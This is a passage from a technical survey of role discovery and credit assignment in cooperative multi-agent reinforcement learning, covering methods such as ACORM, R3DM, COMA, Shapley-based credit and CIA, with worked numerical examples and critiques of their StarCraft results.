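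Jiang and Lu tested the method, called EOI, in a grid maze where four agents start in the centre and eat dots in the surrounding rooms. Under plain QMIX, three agents crowded into the same room, while with EOI the four spread out over four rooms and ate more dots. The method has trouble getting started because the classifier cannot distinguish agents that all see the same things. They therefore add two terms to the classifier's training, one that encourages more confident predictions and one that encourages similar predictions for nearby moments on one agent's path.

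Mutual information gives this idea a more general form. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward a team for the mutual information between an agent's identity and its trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of its observations and actions:

$$I(\tau;\mathrm{id})=H(\tau)-H(\tau\,|\,\mathrm{id})=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\tau\,|\,\mathrm{id})}{p(\tau)}\right]$$

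$H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is high when the team as a whole follows many different paths. Subtracting the second removes any variety that remains once the agent's identity is known.

Suppose a path amounts to a choice among four rooms. If each of four agents always goes to its own room, the mutual information between agent and room is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If they all go to the same room, it is zero. It is also zero if every agent picks a room uniformly at random in each game, because an agent's identity then doesn't help predict its room. With random picks, two agents are in different rooms three quarters of the time, so their observations may overlap little on average even though no agent has a lasting speciality.

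Li, Wang and colleagues split the mutual information into parts by writing out the probability of a trajectory step by step:

$$I(\tau;\mathrm{id})=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(o_0|\mathrm{id})}{p(o_0)}+\sum_t\log\frac{p(a_t|\tau_t,\mathrm{id})}{p(a_t|\tau_t)}+\sum_t\log\frac{p(o_{t+1}|\tau_t,a_t,\mathrm{id})}{p(o_{t+1}|\tau_t,a_t)}\right]$$

The environment fixes the starting observation $o_0$, so training can ignore that part. The next part is large when agents with the same history choose different actions, and the last is large when agents receive different observations after the same history and action. A path-based measure of this kind therefore includes a comparison of actions.

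Their method, CDS, also computes each agent's Q-value by adding the outputs of a shared network and a private network, with a penalty that keeps the private output small. In a maze similar to Jiang and Lu's, the agents relied more on their private networks in the central room and the corridors, where they had to go separate ways. Inside the outer rooms, they relied more on the shared network and used a common skill to find the dots.

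### Roles computed from an agent's history

EOI and CDS distinguish individual agents, so two agents that do the same job still earn a reward for being different. *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) instead gives each agent a role vector that similar agents can share. It samples the role from a Gaussian distribution that one network computes from the agent's current observation. A second network turns the role into the weights of the agent's policy.

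A role that depends only on the current observation could change at every step. ROMA therefore includes a training term that maximises the mutual information between an agent's role and its trajectory so far, given the current observation. Another term encourages any two agents to have either similar roles or dissimilar trajectories, with dissimilarity measured by a trained network. Unlike observation overlap, this learned measure uses whole histories, but its scale has no fixed meaning outside the trained model.

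In one StarCraft battle, the agents' roles first depended on their positions as they formed an arc around the enemy. By step 8 the roles depended on remaining health, and the healthiest agent moved forward to draw fire away from injured teammates. By step 19 the roles depended on both health and position.

*LDSA* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) relies more directly on the past. A recurrent network summarises everything an agent has observed and done. The method compares this summary with a learned vector for each subtask, and the agent is more likely to select a subtask whose vector matches the summary well. Agents on the same subtask share a policy. One penalty keeps the subtask vectors apart, and another discourages agents from switching subtasks too often. If agents with similar histories need different subtasks, LDSA can separate them only through the identity number in each agent's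 input, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid that dependence on identity. In their method, ACORM, a recurrent network summarises each agent's history as a vector, and K-means periodically sorts these vectors into a preset number of clusters. A second network turns each history vector into a role vector $z_i$. Contrastive learning trains this network by comparing examples, pulling together the role vectors of agents in the same cluster and pushing apart those of agents in different clusters. For agent $i$ in cluster $C$, the quantity to minimise is

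$$L_i=-\log\frac{\sum_{j\in C}\exp(z_i^{\top}Wz_j)}{\sum_{j\in C}\exp(z_i^{\top}Wz_j)+\sum_{j\notin C}\exp(z_i^{\top}Wz_j)}$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix and $z_i^{\top}Wz_j$ scores the similarity of two role vectors. If agents in the same cluster account for half of the total in the denominator, the loss is 0.69. If they account for nine tenths of it, the loss falls to 0.11.

Each agent's policy receives that agent's role vector as an extra input. QMIX's mixing network also uses the role vectors, through an attention mechanism that weights each one according to the state of the battle. This links an agent's path to its share of the credit.

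Hu, Zhang and colleagues traced the clusters through a battle on the MMM2 map, where one medivac, two marauders and seven marines face a larger army. At the start, the marauders were in one cluster and six of the marines were in another. By step 12, the marauders had joined a cluster of marines that was concentrating its fire, and two badly injured marines had split off. By step 40, the marauders and one of those injured marines were dead and formed their own cluster. The first clusters reflect unit type, while the later ones reflect what has happened to the units, so the roles found by this procedure can represent rather different things.

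ACORM achieved the best results on all the "super hard" SMAC maps in its tests. Removing either the contrastive learning or the attention made it worse, though still better than QMIX. *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that performance collapsed on nearly all maps when ACORM no longer reclustered the agents at every step. This may be because outdated clusters do more harm than none, since training then pulls together agents that have stopped behaving alike. Whether or not this is the reason, ACORM's roles seem to be short-lived descriptions of recent behaviour.

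### R3DM and the two drones

*R3DM*, published in 2025 by Harsh Goel and colleagues, starts from a problem with all methods that derive roles from the past. For example, if two drones have to put out two fires and begin with similar observations, such a method is likely to give them the same role, and both fly to the same fire. By the time their histories differ enough for them to receive different roles, it may be too late to split up. ACORM is especially prone to this problem because it aims to make roles independent of the agents' identities.

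To tie roles to future behaviour, Goel and colleagues maximise the mutual information between an agent's role and its next $k$ steps, given its history. They prove that a lower bound on their full objective has two parts. One concerns how well the role vector reflects the agent's history, and R3DM takes ACORM's contrastive learning as its way of maximising that part. The other part is new:

$$I(\tau^{t+1:t+k};z^t\,|\,\tau^t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l=t}^{t+k-1}\log\frac{p(a^l|\tau^l,z^t)}{p(a^l|\tau^l)}+\sum_{l=t}^{t+k-1}\log\frac{p(o^{l+1}|\tau^l,a^l,z^t)}{p(o^{l+1}|\tau^l,a^l)}\right]$$

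This is the CDS formula with a role vector $z$ in place of the identity number and the past held fixed. R3DM turns each sum into a bonus added to the team's reward.

The action bonus compares an agent's action probabilities under its own role with the average of its action probabilities under every team member's role, including its own. If one drone's role always sends it to the left fire and the other drone's role would always send it to the right, the average gives each fire a probability of one half, and the bonus is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If both roles always send it to the same fire, the bonus is zero.

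For the bonus on observations, R3DM trains two dynamics models, which are networks that predict what an agent will see next. Both receive the agent's history, but only one receives its role. In its simplest form, the bonus is

$$\log q(o^{l+1}\,|\,\tau^l,a^l,z^t)-\log p(o^{l+1}\,|\,\tau^l,a^l)$$

with $q$ for the model that knows the role and $p$ for the one that doesn't. If $q$ gives the actual next observation a probability of 0.6 and $p$ gives it 0.3, the bonus is again 0.69. In practice a weight on the first term adjusts the balance between varied paths and paths that fit their roles.

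The drone example fits the bonus for actions better than the bonus for observations. A drone that has already turned left will see the same thing next, whatever its role. Knowing the role can improve a prediction of the drone's next observation only if the role provides information missing from the drone's history and action, such as where a teammate is likely to be.

R3DM also keeps the dependence on the past, because its role vectors still come from ACORM's encoder. So two drones with the same inputs would receive the same role unless some randomness separated them. With identical roles, the bonus for actions would be zero, but the bonuses can enlarge a small initial difference, much as EOI's classifier does.

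Goel and colleagues also keep the prediction horizon short, setting $k$ to one step. Predicting two steps ahead did not significantly improve performance, and predicting five or ten made it worse, probably because prediction errors accumulate. The models use only one agent's history, and the paper lists the omission of teammates' actions as a limitation.

### How much R3DM gains

Goel and colleagues compared R3DM with QMIX and five newer methods, including ACORM, CDS and CIA, which distinguishes agents by their credit for the team's reward. They ran every method on six difficult SMAC maps with five random seeds. R3DM had the highest final win rates on corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, three of the hardest maps. They report that it improved the final win rate by up to 20%, for example on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and SMACv2's protoss_10_vs_11.

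The results on SMACv2 are more mixed, but they matter more for the claim about roles because agents there cannot succeed by memorising a fixed part. In two of the three battles with five units a side, R3DM earned more reward than ACORM but only matched its win rate. In the third, it did better than the other methods. When ten units faced eleven, no method made sufficient progress, and Goel and colleagues describe R3DM as only marginally faster to learn. The headline figure is therefore at the upper end of R3DM's gains, and part of it comes from a setting where all the methods struggled.

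One recorded battle on 3s5z_vs_3s6z shows the kind of role R3DM is meant to produce. At step 20, one of R3DM's stalkers was leading three enemy zealots away while the rest of its army split into two groups and attacked the weakened main enemy force. ACORM's agents also started with distinct role vectors, but by step 20 they were all attacking together, and they later lost. The decoy's path is clearly different from its teammates' paths, and its observations would overlap little with theirs. This is a single chosen example, so it doesn't show how often such decoys appear.

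Further tests on the same map suggest that the bonuses account for much of the gain. With the bonuses but without contrastive learning, R3DM still beat ACORM. Varying the number of role clusters between two and eight did not significantly affect final performance, although learning was fastest with three. If the clusters corresponded closely to jobs that the battle requires, having too few should probably have reduced performance more.

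### ExRole and the histories of language-model teams

*ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to teams of language models, where a path is a record of searches, messages and answers. Three agents, taking turns, share up to six turns to answer a question that requires combining facts from several documents. On each turn, an agent either searches or gives the final answer, and it can leave a short message for its teammates.

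ExRole describes an agent's behaviour up to a given turn with 30 numbers, such as how often it has searched, how early it acted and whether it found useful evidence. A network compresses these numbers into a vector and is trained to predict the agent's next action, whether the agent will find evidence later, and the team's final reward. Like R3DM, ExRole ties roles to the future, but it uses future events only as prediction targets, not as inputs. K-means then groups the vectors. Fixed rules match each group to one of four job titles and generate a short instruction for it, which is added to an agent's prompt in later episodes.

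The three roles for the MuSiQue benchmark, Researcher, Analyst and Verifier, came from 64 earlier episodes. Liu and colleagues tested the resulting teams on 200 questions from MuSiQue and 200 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar benchmark. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Team | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 16.5 | 36.5 |
| Three agents without roles | 20.0 | 38.0 |
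| Hand-written roles | 13.0 | 31.5 |
| Random role prompts | 16.5 | 36.0 |
| ExRole's roles, mismatched | 8.5 | 42.3 |
| ExRole's roles, shared weights | 31.5 | 49.0 |
| ExRole's roles, partly separate weights | 30.0 | 50.0 |

Roles taken from past episodes did best on both benchmarks, and hand-written ones did worse than having no roles. Mismatched roles did worst on MuSiQue but beat a team without roles on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so some of the gain there may not depend on giving each agent the right role. The two full versions of ExRole also share a training objective that rewards individual turns, which could explain part of the difference if the other teams trained without it. Letting each role adjust which of the model's trainable weights it used made no reliable difference.

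Liu and colleagues also checked whether the roles merely stood for particular agents or speaking positions. They rotated the speaking order and the assignment of roles over 3,600 episodes without retraining the models. The Researcher searched on 96.6% of its turns, the Analyst on 85.8% and the Verifier on 61.3%. Knowing an agent's role reduced the error in predicting its action by about 19%, even after accounting for the agent's identity and the stage of the episode. Behaviour clearly changed with the role, but each role comes with a written instruction, so the test mainly shows that any of the agents will follow the instruction it is given.

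These search rates are an action mix, and many of ExRole's 30 inputs are also rates and counts of actions. The agents have no map to move across, so their history is much closer to an action-based role with timing and results added. Roles also stay fixed within an episode, so an agent cannot switch roles as a marine does under ACORM. In a harder test on HotpotQA, where the agents had to search all of Wikipedia, ExRole's roles did not outperform the strongest alternatives.

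## The view that a role is a contribution to the team's value

A team's goal is to earn reward, so an agent's role is arguably what it adds to that reward. Its actions and trajectory are only means to that end. Suppose two units stand side by side for a whole battle and fire at the same enemy, but one does three times as much damage per shot. They take the same mix of actions and see nearly the same ground, so their actions and trajectories don't distinguish them, but losing the stronger unit would hurt the team more.

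Conversely, a contribution-based definition can give the same role to agents that observe different things. Two guards at opposite gates see nothing in common, but each adds the same amount to the team's value if an attack is equally likely at either gate.

The drawback of this view is that nobody can observe a contribution directly. Dividing the team's shared reward requires either an estimate or a thought experiment about what would have happened otherwise. Researchers also use the word "contribution" for at least three quantities, which can differ completely for the same team. The value gap compares the agents' Q-values. Gradient credit is how strongly the team's Q-value responds to one agent's Q-value. Marginal contribution is what the team loses without the agent.

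### The value gap

Hu and colleagues treat an agent's Q-value as its contribution. They reason that a good credit assignment method passes the reward on to each agent according to its contribution. The agent's Q-value estimates the reward passed on, so it should measure the contribution. Their role distance is the value gap:

$$d^{\,i,j}=\frac{|Q_i-Q_j|}{\max_k Q_k}$$

The text around the formula mentions the largest value *difference* in the team, which leaves the denominator unclear. The denominator can't be that difference, because dividing by it would give any team of four an average of at least 0.5, and the reported average for the four marines in 4m_vs_4z is 0.06.

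Dividing by the largest value keeps the gap in the range 0 to 1 only if no Q-value is negative. That assumption is reasonable for StarCraft, where the default reward is never negative. It fails in an MPE task such as SimpleSpread, where the team's total reward is a negative number in the hundreds. For example, Q-values of −5 and −6 would give a negative distance, −0.2.

In StarCraft, the average gap is above 0.5 in all three battles fought by the mixed team 1s1m1h1M, which fits the measure's original purpose of detecting differences in type. Other battles fit less well. The gap is below 0.1 in 1c1s1z_vs_1c1s3z, where the team's units are also all different, but 0.25 for the four identical marines in 4m_vs_3z.

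### Moving value from one agent to another

A more basic problem is that Hu and colleagues take their measurements from VDN, which fits only the sum of the agents' Q-values to the team's reward, and many different sets of Q-values have the same sum.

If the best actions of two agents have Q-values of 6 and 5, the team's Q-value is 11 and the value gap is 1/6, or about 0.17. Adding 3 to every Q-value of the first agent and subtracting 3 from every Q-value of the second changes the values of the best actions to 9 and 2, which still add up to 11. Each agent still ranks its actions in the same order, so both behave as before, but the gap is now 7/9, or about 0.78. From the original values, a shift of 5 instead of 3 would make the gap 1, and a shift of 0.5 in the opposite direction would make it 0.

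VDN's training error is the same for all of these versions, because both the prediction and its target depend only on sums of the agents' values. A team can therefore behave exactly as before and still cross the threshold of 0.5, above which Hu and colleagues advise against a learned mixing network.

What training does determine is the subject of a theorem by Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*. In the simplest case, where every agent sees the full state $s$ and the agents choose their actions independently, one round of fitting gives

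$$Q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[y(s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big]-\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[y(s,\mathbf{a})\big]+w_i(s),\qquad \sum_i w_i(s)=0$$

Here $y$ is the training target, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best joint action afterwards. The first term is the average target when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and its teammates act as they do in the training data. The second term subtracts most of the overall average target. The last term, $w_i$, can take any values that sum to zero over the team. Wang and colleagues ignore it because it affects neither the agents' choices nor the team's Q-value. Ignoring it is sensible for training a team, but the value gap depends on it.

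Even with $w_i$ at zero, the Q-values are not contributions in the ordinary sense. Averaged over an agent's own actions, the formula gives $\mathbb{E}[y]/n$, an equal share of the team's value. The Q-value of an agent's best action exceeds that share only by the amount that action improves on the agent's average action. If a team of four has a value of 20 in some state, each share is 5. If one agent acts at random 5% of the time and each random action lowers the team's value by 4, its best action has a Q-value of 5.2. A teammate whose actions make no difference has a Q-value of 5, only 0.2 less.

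Gaps above 0.5 must therefore have another source. One possibility is that the training data include many actions from earlier, more random policies. Another is that StarCraft agents see only part of the state. Only an agent with a good view of the fighting can predict the coming reward, so its network will probably learn to represent the changing part of the team's value. The gap would then reflect differences in agents' ability to predict the reward rather than in their contributions to it.

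The third possibility is the arbitrary term $w_i$. If each agent stores its Q-values in a table, every VDN update for a state adds the same amount to one entry in each agent's table. The difference between two agents' totals for that state therefore keeps its initial value. This does not hold exactly for neural networks, but their random starting weights could still influence the final division. Hu and colleagues ran eight random seeds, but averaging over seeds would not cancel such an effect, because the gap is an absolute difference and is never negative. Checking whether the same units have high Q-values in every run would be more informative.

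Comparing the gap in value between each agent's best and average actions would remove $w_i$. This gap would measure how much an agent's choices matter, but it would still give no credit to a unit that helps the team just by being there.

### Gradient credit

Gradient credit avoids the shift problem because it looks at changes in Q-values. For agent $i$ it is

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}$$

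Under VDN, each agent's gradient credit is always 1, because the team's Q-value is the unweighted sum of the agents' Q-values. The difference in gradient credit between agents is therefore always zero, even for the mixed StarCraft team, which has a value gap above 0.5. Gradient credit can distinguish agents only under a method such as QMIX.

The team's behaviour still does not determine an agent's gradient credit, because the scale of the agent's Q-values is arbitrary. Suppose a mixing network computes $Q_{tot}=2Q_1+Q_2$, and the two agents' Q-values are 3 and 5. The team's Q-value is 11 and the gradient credits are 2 and 1. Doubling all of the first agent's Q-values and halving its weight gives $Q_{tot}=Q_1+Q_2$ with values of 6 and 5. The total and both agents' choices are unchanged, but both credits are now 1.

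Multiplying each credit by the agent's Q-value would cancel the change of scale, since $2\times3$ equals $1\times6$, but it would bring back the shift problem. Credits, Q-values and their products can't be read as facts about the team without a further rule for choosing among equivalent networks.

### What the team would lose

Marginal contribution is closer to the everyday meaning of the word. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces its use in this field to the difference rewards of Wolpert and Tumer (2001), which reward an agent with the gap between what the team earned and what it would have earned without that agent. In the version given by Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, a default action $c^a$ replaces the action of agent $a$:

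$$D^a=r(s,\mathbf{u})-r\big(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},c^a)\big)$$

If the team earned 10 and would have earned 7 had the agent taken the default action, the agent's difference reward $D^a$ is 3. The subtracted 7 does not depend on what the agent did, so any change of action that raises $D^a$ raises the team's reward by the same amount.

The method is expensive, however. It usually needs a simulator and a separate simulated outcome for each agent, and somebody has to choose the default action. Foerster and colleagues designed COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, to avoid both requirements. A central network, the critic, learns the team's Q-value for joint actions. The credit for an agent's action is that value minus the average over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by its own policy:

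$$A^a(s,\mathbf{u})=Q(s,\mathbf{u})-\sum_{u'}\pi^a(u'\,|\,\tau^a)\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},u')\big)$$

Suppose the team's Q-value is 10 if a marine attacks and 6 if it retreats, with its teammates' actions held fixed. If the marine is equally likely to do either, the average is 8, so attacking gets a credit of +2 and retreating gets −2. The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and calculates the values of all the marine's actions in one pass, so if the marine has ten actions, the critic needs ten outputs instead of one for every joint action.

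*A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) says that COMA's average measures an agent's contribution accurately if the agent has tried each action often enough in that state. Even then, COMA is a poor measure of roles, because the credit it gives an agent is always zero when averaged over the agent's own policy. This property is useful in training, since it means that subtracting the average doesn't bias the result, but it also means that COMA can rank one agent's actions and not the agents in a team. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state gets zero credit there, even if the team would fail without that agent.

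Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between VDN and COMA with a task where every joint action earns the same reward. With $w_i$ set to zero, VDN gives each agent a share of $1/n$, while COMA gives each agent nothing. VDN's answer is defensible because the reward has to be credited to someone, and COMA's because no agent's choice affected it.

### Sharing a prize

Contributions measured by removing one agent at a time may not add up to the team's value. Suppose two agents, A and B, can replace each other, so the team wins a prize worth $V$ if at least one of them reaches a goal, and both reach it. Without A the team still wins, so A's marginal contribution is 0. The same is true of B, so the contributions add up to 0 rather than $V$. If the prize instead requires both agents to reach the goal, removing either one loses the whole prize, so each has a marginal contribution of $V$ and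 the contributions add up to $2V$.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, considers every possible group of teammates. If $v(C)$ is what a group $C$ can earn, agent $i$'s Shapley value in a team $N$ of $n$ agents is

$$\Phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\Big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\Big]$$

If the agents join in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $C$ are already there when agent $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is therefore what an agent adds on arrival, averaged over all orders. When either agent alone can get the prize, the first to arrive adds $V$ and the second adds 0, and when the prize requires both, these amounts are swapped. Each agent arrives first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is $V/2$ in both cases.

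A third case, where A is essential but B and C can replace each other, separates the agents:

| What wins the prize | Loss if one agent is removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A: 0, B: 0 | A: V/2, B: V/2 |
| A and B | A: V, B: V | A: V/2, B: V/2 |
| A with B or C | A: V, B: 0, C: 0 | A: 2V/3, B: V/6, C: V/6 |

The Shapley values always add up to what the full team earns. Agents that add the same amount to every group get the same share, and an agent that never adds anything gets zero. These properties make the Shapley value attractive for dividing a reward, but it doesn't show how much the team depends on each agent. Two agents that can each do the job alone have the same Shapley values as two that can only do it together, although losing one agent is harmless in the first team and disastrous in the second. An engineer deciding which robot needs a backup should therefore look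 at how much the team loses when each robot is removed.

VDN's Q-values match the Shapley values in the first two cases if $w_i$ is zero and the agents rarely explore, because each agent then gets an equal share. In the third case, VDN would give all three agents $V/3$, so the match in the first two cases comes only from their symmetry.

### What replaces a missing agent

Calculating any of the figures in the table requires knowing what the team would do without A. In a simulation, some default has to take A's place. Suppose A is a sturdy unit that stands at the front and absorbs enemy fire but does little damage. If the default is to stop, the unit still absorbs fire, and its marginal contribution is close to zero. If the default is to remove it from the map, its teammates may all die, and its contribution is large. Random movements would give another figure.

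The loss in team value from removing an agent also depends on whether its teammates keep their old policies or retrain. If they keep them, the loss shows how much the current arrangement depends on the agent. If they retrain, they may learn to manage without it, and the loss shows how hard the agent is to replace. A reported contribution means little unless the report states both choices.

The Shapley value makes this problem worse because it requires a value for every group of agents. Any one agent could join 16 different groups in a team of five, and about 67 million in a team of 27, the size used in SMAC's largest battles. *Shapley Machine* (2025) and *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) both describe Shapley-based learning as notoriously unstable, and the second attributes this to the large number of group values to learn. Both train a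 network to satisfy the Shapley value's defining properties instead of calculating the value from its formula.

HIS, first released in November 2025, divides only half of the team's value by Shapley value and splits the other half equally among the agents. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, compare the scheme to a salary with a bonus. In the third case above, A would receive $V/2$ and B and C would receive $V/4$ each. The rewards are deliberately more equal than the agents' estimated contributions.

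To estimate the Shapley part, HIS takes past actions from its memory and samples a few random groups for each agent. It masks the actions of agents outside the group and uses the critic to estimate the agent's contribution. Ding and colleagues list settings of only two groups per agent for one family of tasks and three for another. Sampling more groups improved performance but took more computation.

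HIS masks missing agents by default, but its critic's estimates for masked teams are doubtful. The critic learns from the actions of complete teams, so a team with masked members may be unlike anything in its training data. If masking means setting an action to zero, as is common, the missing agent also remains physically present. In Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where each agent controls part of a simulated robot's body, a "missing" joint would go limp but stay attached.

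Ding and colleagues prove that their division lies in the Core, meaning that no group of agents receives less than it could earn alone. The proof requires a convex game, in which an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. Two agents that are both needed to win a prize $V$ satisfy this condition. Two agents that could each win $V$ alone violate it, and no division is then in the Core, because each agent would have to receive at least $V$ and there is only $V$ to divide. StarCraft battles with overkill probably violate it too, because an extra shooter adds little once the others can kill the target.

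Despite these gaps in the theory, the method did best on all 21 tasks tested, which covered MPE, two-handed robot manipulation and simulated robot bodies. Ding and colleagues also tested two variants on three of the tasks. Performance fell significantly when they replaced the Shapley part with the shared reward. It also fell when they used Shapley values alone, especially where the agents' actions were closely linked. Individual credit therefore seems to help as a supplement to the shared reward. The tests did not compare the estimated contributions with what the team would really lose, so they do not show that the estimates are accurate.

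A method named after Shapley may not use the Shapley value. SHARP, presented in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains teams of language-model agents in which a planner gives subtasks to workers. The paper sets out the Shapley formula but uses a simpler credit for each worker, which is how much the final answer's correctness changes when a mask removes that worker's part of the record. If two workers both find the decisive fact, they may each get zero credit, as in the first case above. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' positive credits, so it would also be zero. SHARP reduces this problem by also rewarding every agent when the final answer is correct. It averaged 32.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for the best method that gave all agents the same reward for the outcome.

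### Making credit distinct

The methods above try to credit agents accurately. In *Contrastive Identity-Aware Learning for Multi-Agent Value Decomposition*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) instead try to make each agent recognisable from its credit. They argue that earlier methods for producing varied behaviour, such as EOI and CDS, focus on the agents' networks and overlook the mixing network through which those networks learn. If the mixing network gives every agent similar credit, they expect the agents to come to behave similarly, as in their football example, where all the players chase the ball.

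Liu and colleagues tested whether QMIX's mixing network uses the agents' identities. At every training epoch, they shuffled the order in which the agents' Q-values entered the network, so no input position belonged to a particular agent. Shuffled QMIX performed about as well as ordinary QMIX on 2c_vs_64zg and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. They then converted the gradient credits at each step into shares that add up to 1. In 30 recorded battles, the shares were similar under shuffled and ordinary QMIX.

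They conclude that QMIX's credit is ambiguous and that this limits the team. The test supports the first claim better than the second. It shows that QMIX did not need fixed input positions to reach its usual performance. However, each agent's own network can also set the scale of its Q-values, so some of the information about which agents matter may have moved into those networks.

Their method, Contrastive Identity-Aware learning or CIA, records an agent's gradient credit at every step of a battle as a list $x^k$. Each agent also has a learned identity vector $w^k$ of the same length. An extra term in training minimises

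$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(x^k\cdot w^k)}{\sum_{k'}\exp(x^{k'}\cdot w^k)}$$

averaged over agents. This loss is low when an agent's identity vector matches its own credit history better than its teammates' histories. With two agents, it is about 0.69 when the histories are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are clearly different. Minimising it raises a lower bound on the mutual information between an agent's identity and its credit history. CDS uses the same kind of objective for paths.

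This loss does not measure whether the credit is correct, so it pushes even interchangeable agents towards different credit histories. It can also fall without any change in behaviour. If the network doubles one agent's weight and halves its Q-values, the credits become easier to tell apart, but the agents still choose the same actions. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether CIA changes what agents do.

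The first experiment is a game called Turn, played on a five-by-five grid. Each of two agents sees only the three-by-three block around it and may eat only apples of its own colour. Apples of the two colours appear alternately, starting with the first agent's. While one agent has its turn, fences trap the other. The team earns 10 when the free agent eats its apple and loses 1 when the trapped agent moves or the free agent hits the border. A game lasts 100 steps.

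Adding CIA to QMIX improved performance. In a sampled game, the two agents' credits rose in alternation, matching their turns, while plain QMIX sometimes gave more credit to the trapped agent. Turn illustrates why timing matters for contributions. Only one agent can earn anything at any one moment, but both do the same job and earn the same amount over the whole game, so an average would show no difference between them.

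Liu and colleagues tested CIA in StarCraft by adding it to QMIX and to QPLEX, which combines the agents' Q-values more flexibly than QMIX. The table gives average win rates in percent over the last 500,000 training steps, with five runs each.

| Battle | QMIX | QMIX with CIA | QPLEX | QPLEX with CIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10m_vs_11m | 89 | 95 | 80 | 82 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 91 | 95 | 83 | 88 |
| 7sz | 33 | 29 | 49 | 58 |
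| 6h_vs_8z | 36 | 49 | 13 | 63 |
| corridor | 58 | 80 | 38 | 27 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 38 | 87 | 16 | 55 |

CIA raised the win rate in ten of the twelve comparisons. QMIX's largest gain was on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where its standard deviation also fell from 34 points to 4. In the other comparisons, win rates often varied more between runs than between methods. On 6h_vs_8z, for example, QMIX's standard deviation was 36 points and CIA's gain was 13. Liu and colleagues chose the weight of the CIA loss separately for each battle and each method, from eight candidates, which probably inflates the results somewhat.

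They attribute the gains mainly to teams of different unit types and call every battle except 10m_vs_11m heterogeneous. But the learning side has only colossi in 2c_vs_64zg, only hydralisks in 6h_vs_8z and only zealots in corridor, so QMIX's 22-point gain on corridor came from six identical units. If distinct credit caused that gain, it did so by helping the units divide the work, since they had no differences in type to exploit.

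A simpler version of the loss, which trained a classifier to identify the agent from its credit history, did about as well as CIA on 10m_vs_11m and 2c_vs_64zg. It did much worse on corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z and varied widely between runs. The method of separating the credits clearly matters, as well as the aim.

Liu and colleagues claim that distinct credit can promote varied behaviour, but that varied behaviour does not promote distinct credit. Their evidence for the first part is the win rates and some recorded battles. On corridor, one agent leads most of the enemies away while the others surround the rest. On 6h_vs_8z, three agents take turns attacking, so that the enemy wastes time running back and forth. These are convincing examples of teamwork, but they are selected examples. Applying a measure such as SND to the same teams with and without CIA would directly test whether distinct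 credit promotes varied behaviour.

The main evidence for the second half is that methods aimed at the agents' behaviour did worse. EOI won 30% of battles on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and none on corridor. A version of CDS won 52% on corridor and none on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but Liu and colleagues had removed its private networks to make the comparison even, which took away much of what makes CDS distinctive. Low win rates also don't show whether the credits became more distinct under these methods, and the credit comparison covered only QMIX, shuffled QMIX and QMIX with CIA.

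VDN's design fixes every agent's gradient credit at 1, so differences in behaviour cannot make credit distinct. The agents can still learn to behave differently, because each agent's Q-values depend on its own observations and actions. For example, three stalkers and five zealots trained with VDN can learn to divide the work.

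## Do the three definitions pick out the same roles? Grid-world and StarCraft cases

A goalkeeper and a striker act differently, stand in different places and help their team in different ways, so all three definitions would give them different roles. If the definitions agreed like this in every trained team, one measure would be enough, and the obvious choice would be the one that needs the least compute. Thought experiments can show whether the measures can disagree, and data from trained teams can show whether they do in practice.

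### Constructed cases on a grid

These cases are constructed, and nobody has trained agents on them. Two agents move on a grid, each occupying one square and seeing the three-by-three block around it. When the agents are $a$ columns and $b$ rows apart, with both numbers at most 3, their blocks share $(3-a)(3-b)$ of nine squares. The largest possible overlap is 6/9, or 0.67, which occurs when the agents' squares share an edge. An agent's marginal contribution is what the team loses over a game if that agent is removed and its teammate keeps the same policy.

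In the baseline case, two equally strong agents walk side by side along adjacent lanes, and each lifts a fruit worth 1 at the end. They take the same action at every step, their overlap is 6/9, and the team loses 1 if either agent is removed.

In the chest case, the agents stand next to each other at a chest that stays open only while someone holds its lever. Both can reach the lever and the coins. A game lasts ten steps, and on each step one agent holds the lever while the other takes out a coin worth 0.1. One agent holds for nine steps and collects for one, and its teammate does the reverse. Their action mixes are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which gives an action-based distance of 3.5. Their overlap is still 6/9. If either agent is removed, the team gets no coins, so each contributes 1.

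In the corners case, the agents are near opposite corners of a ten-by-ten grid. They move at the same time. Each walks a loop of one step east, south, west and north, then picks a fruit worth 1. Their actions and contributions are the same, but they never see any of the same squares.

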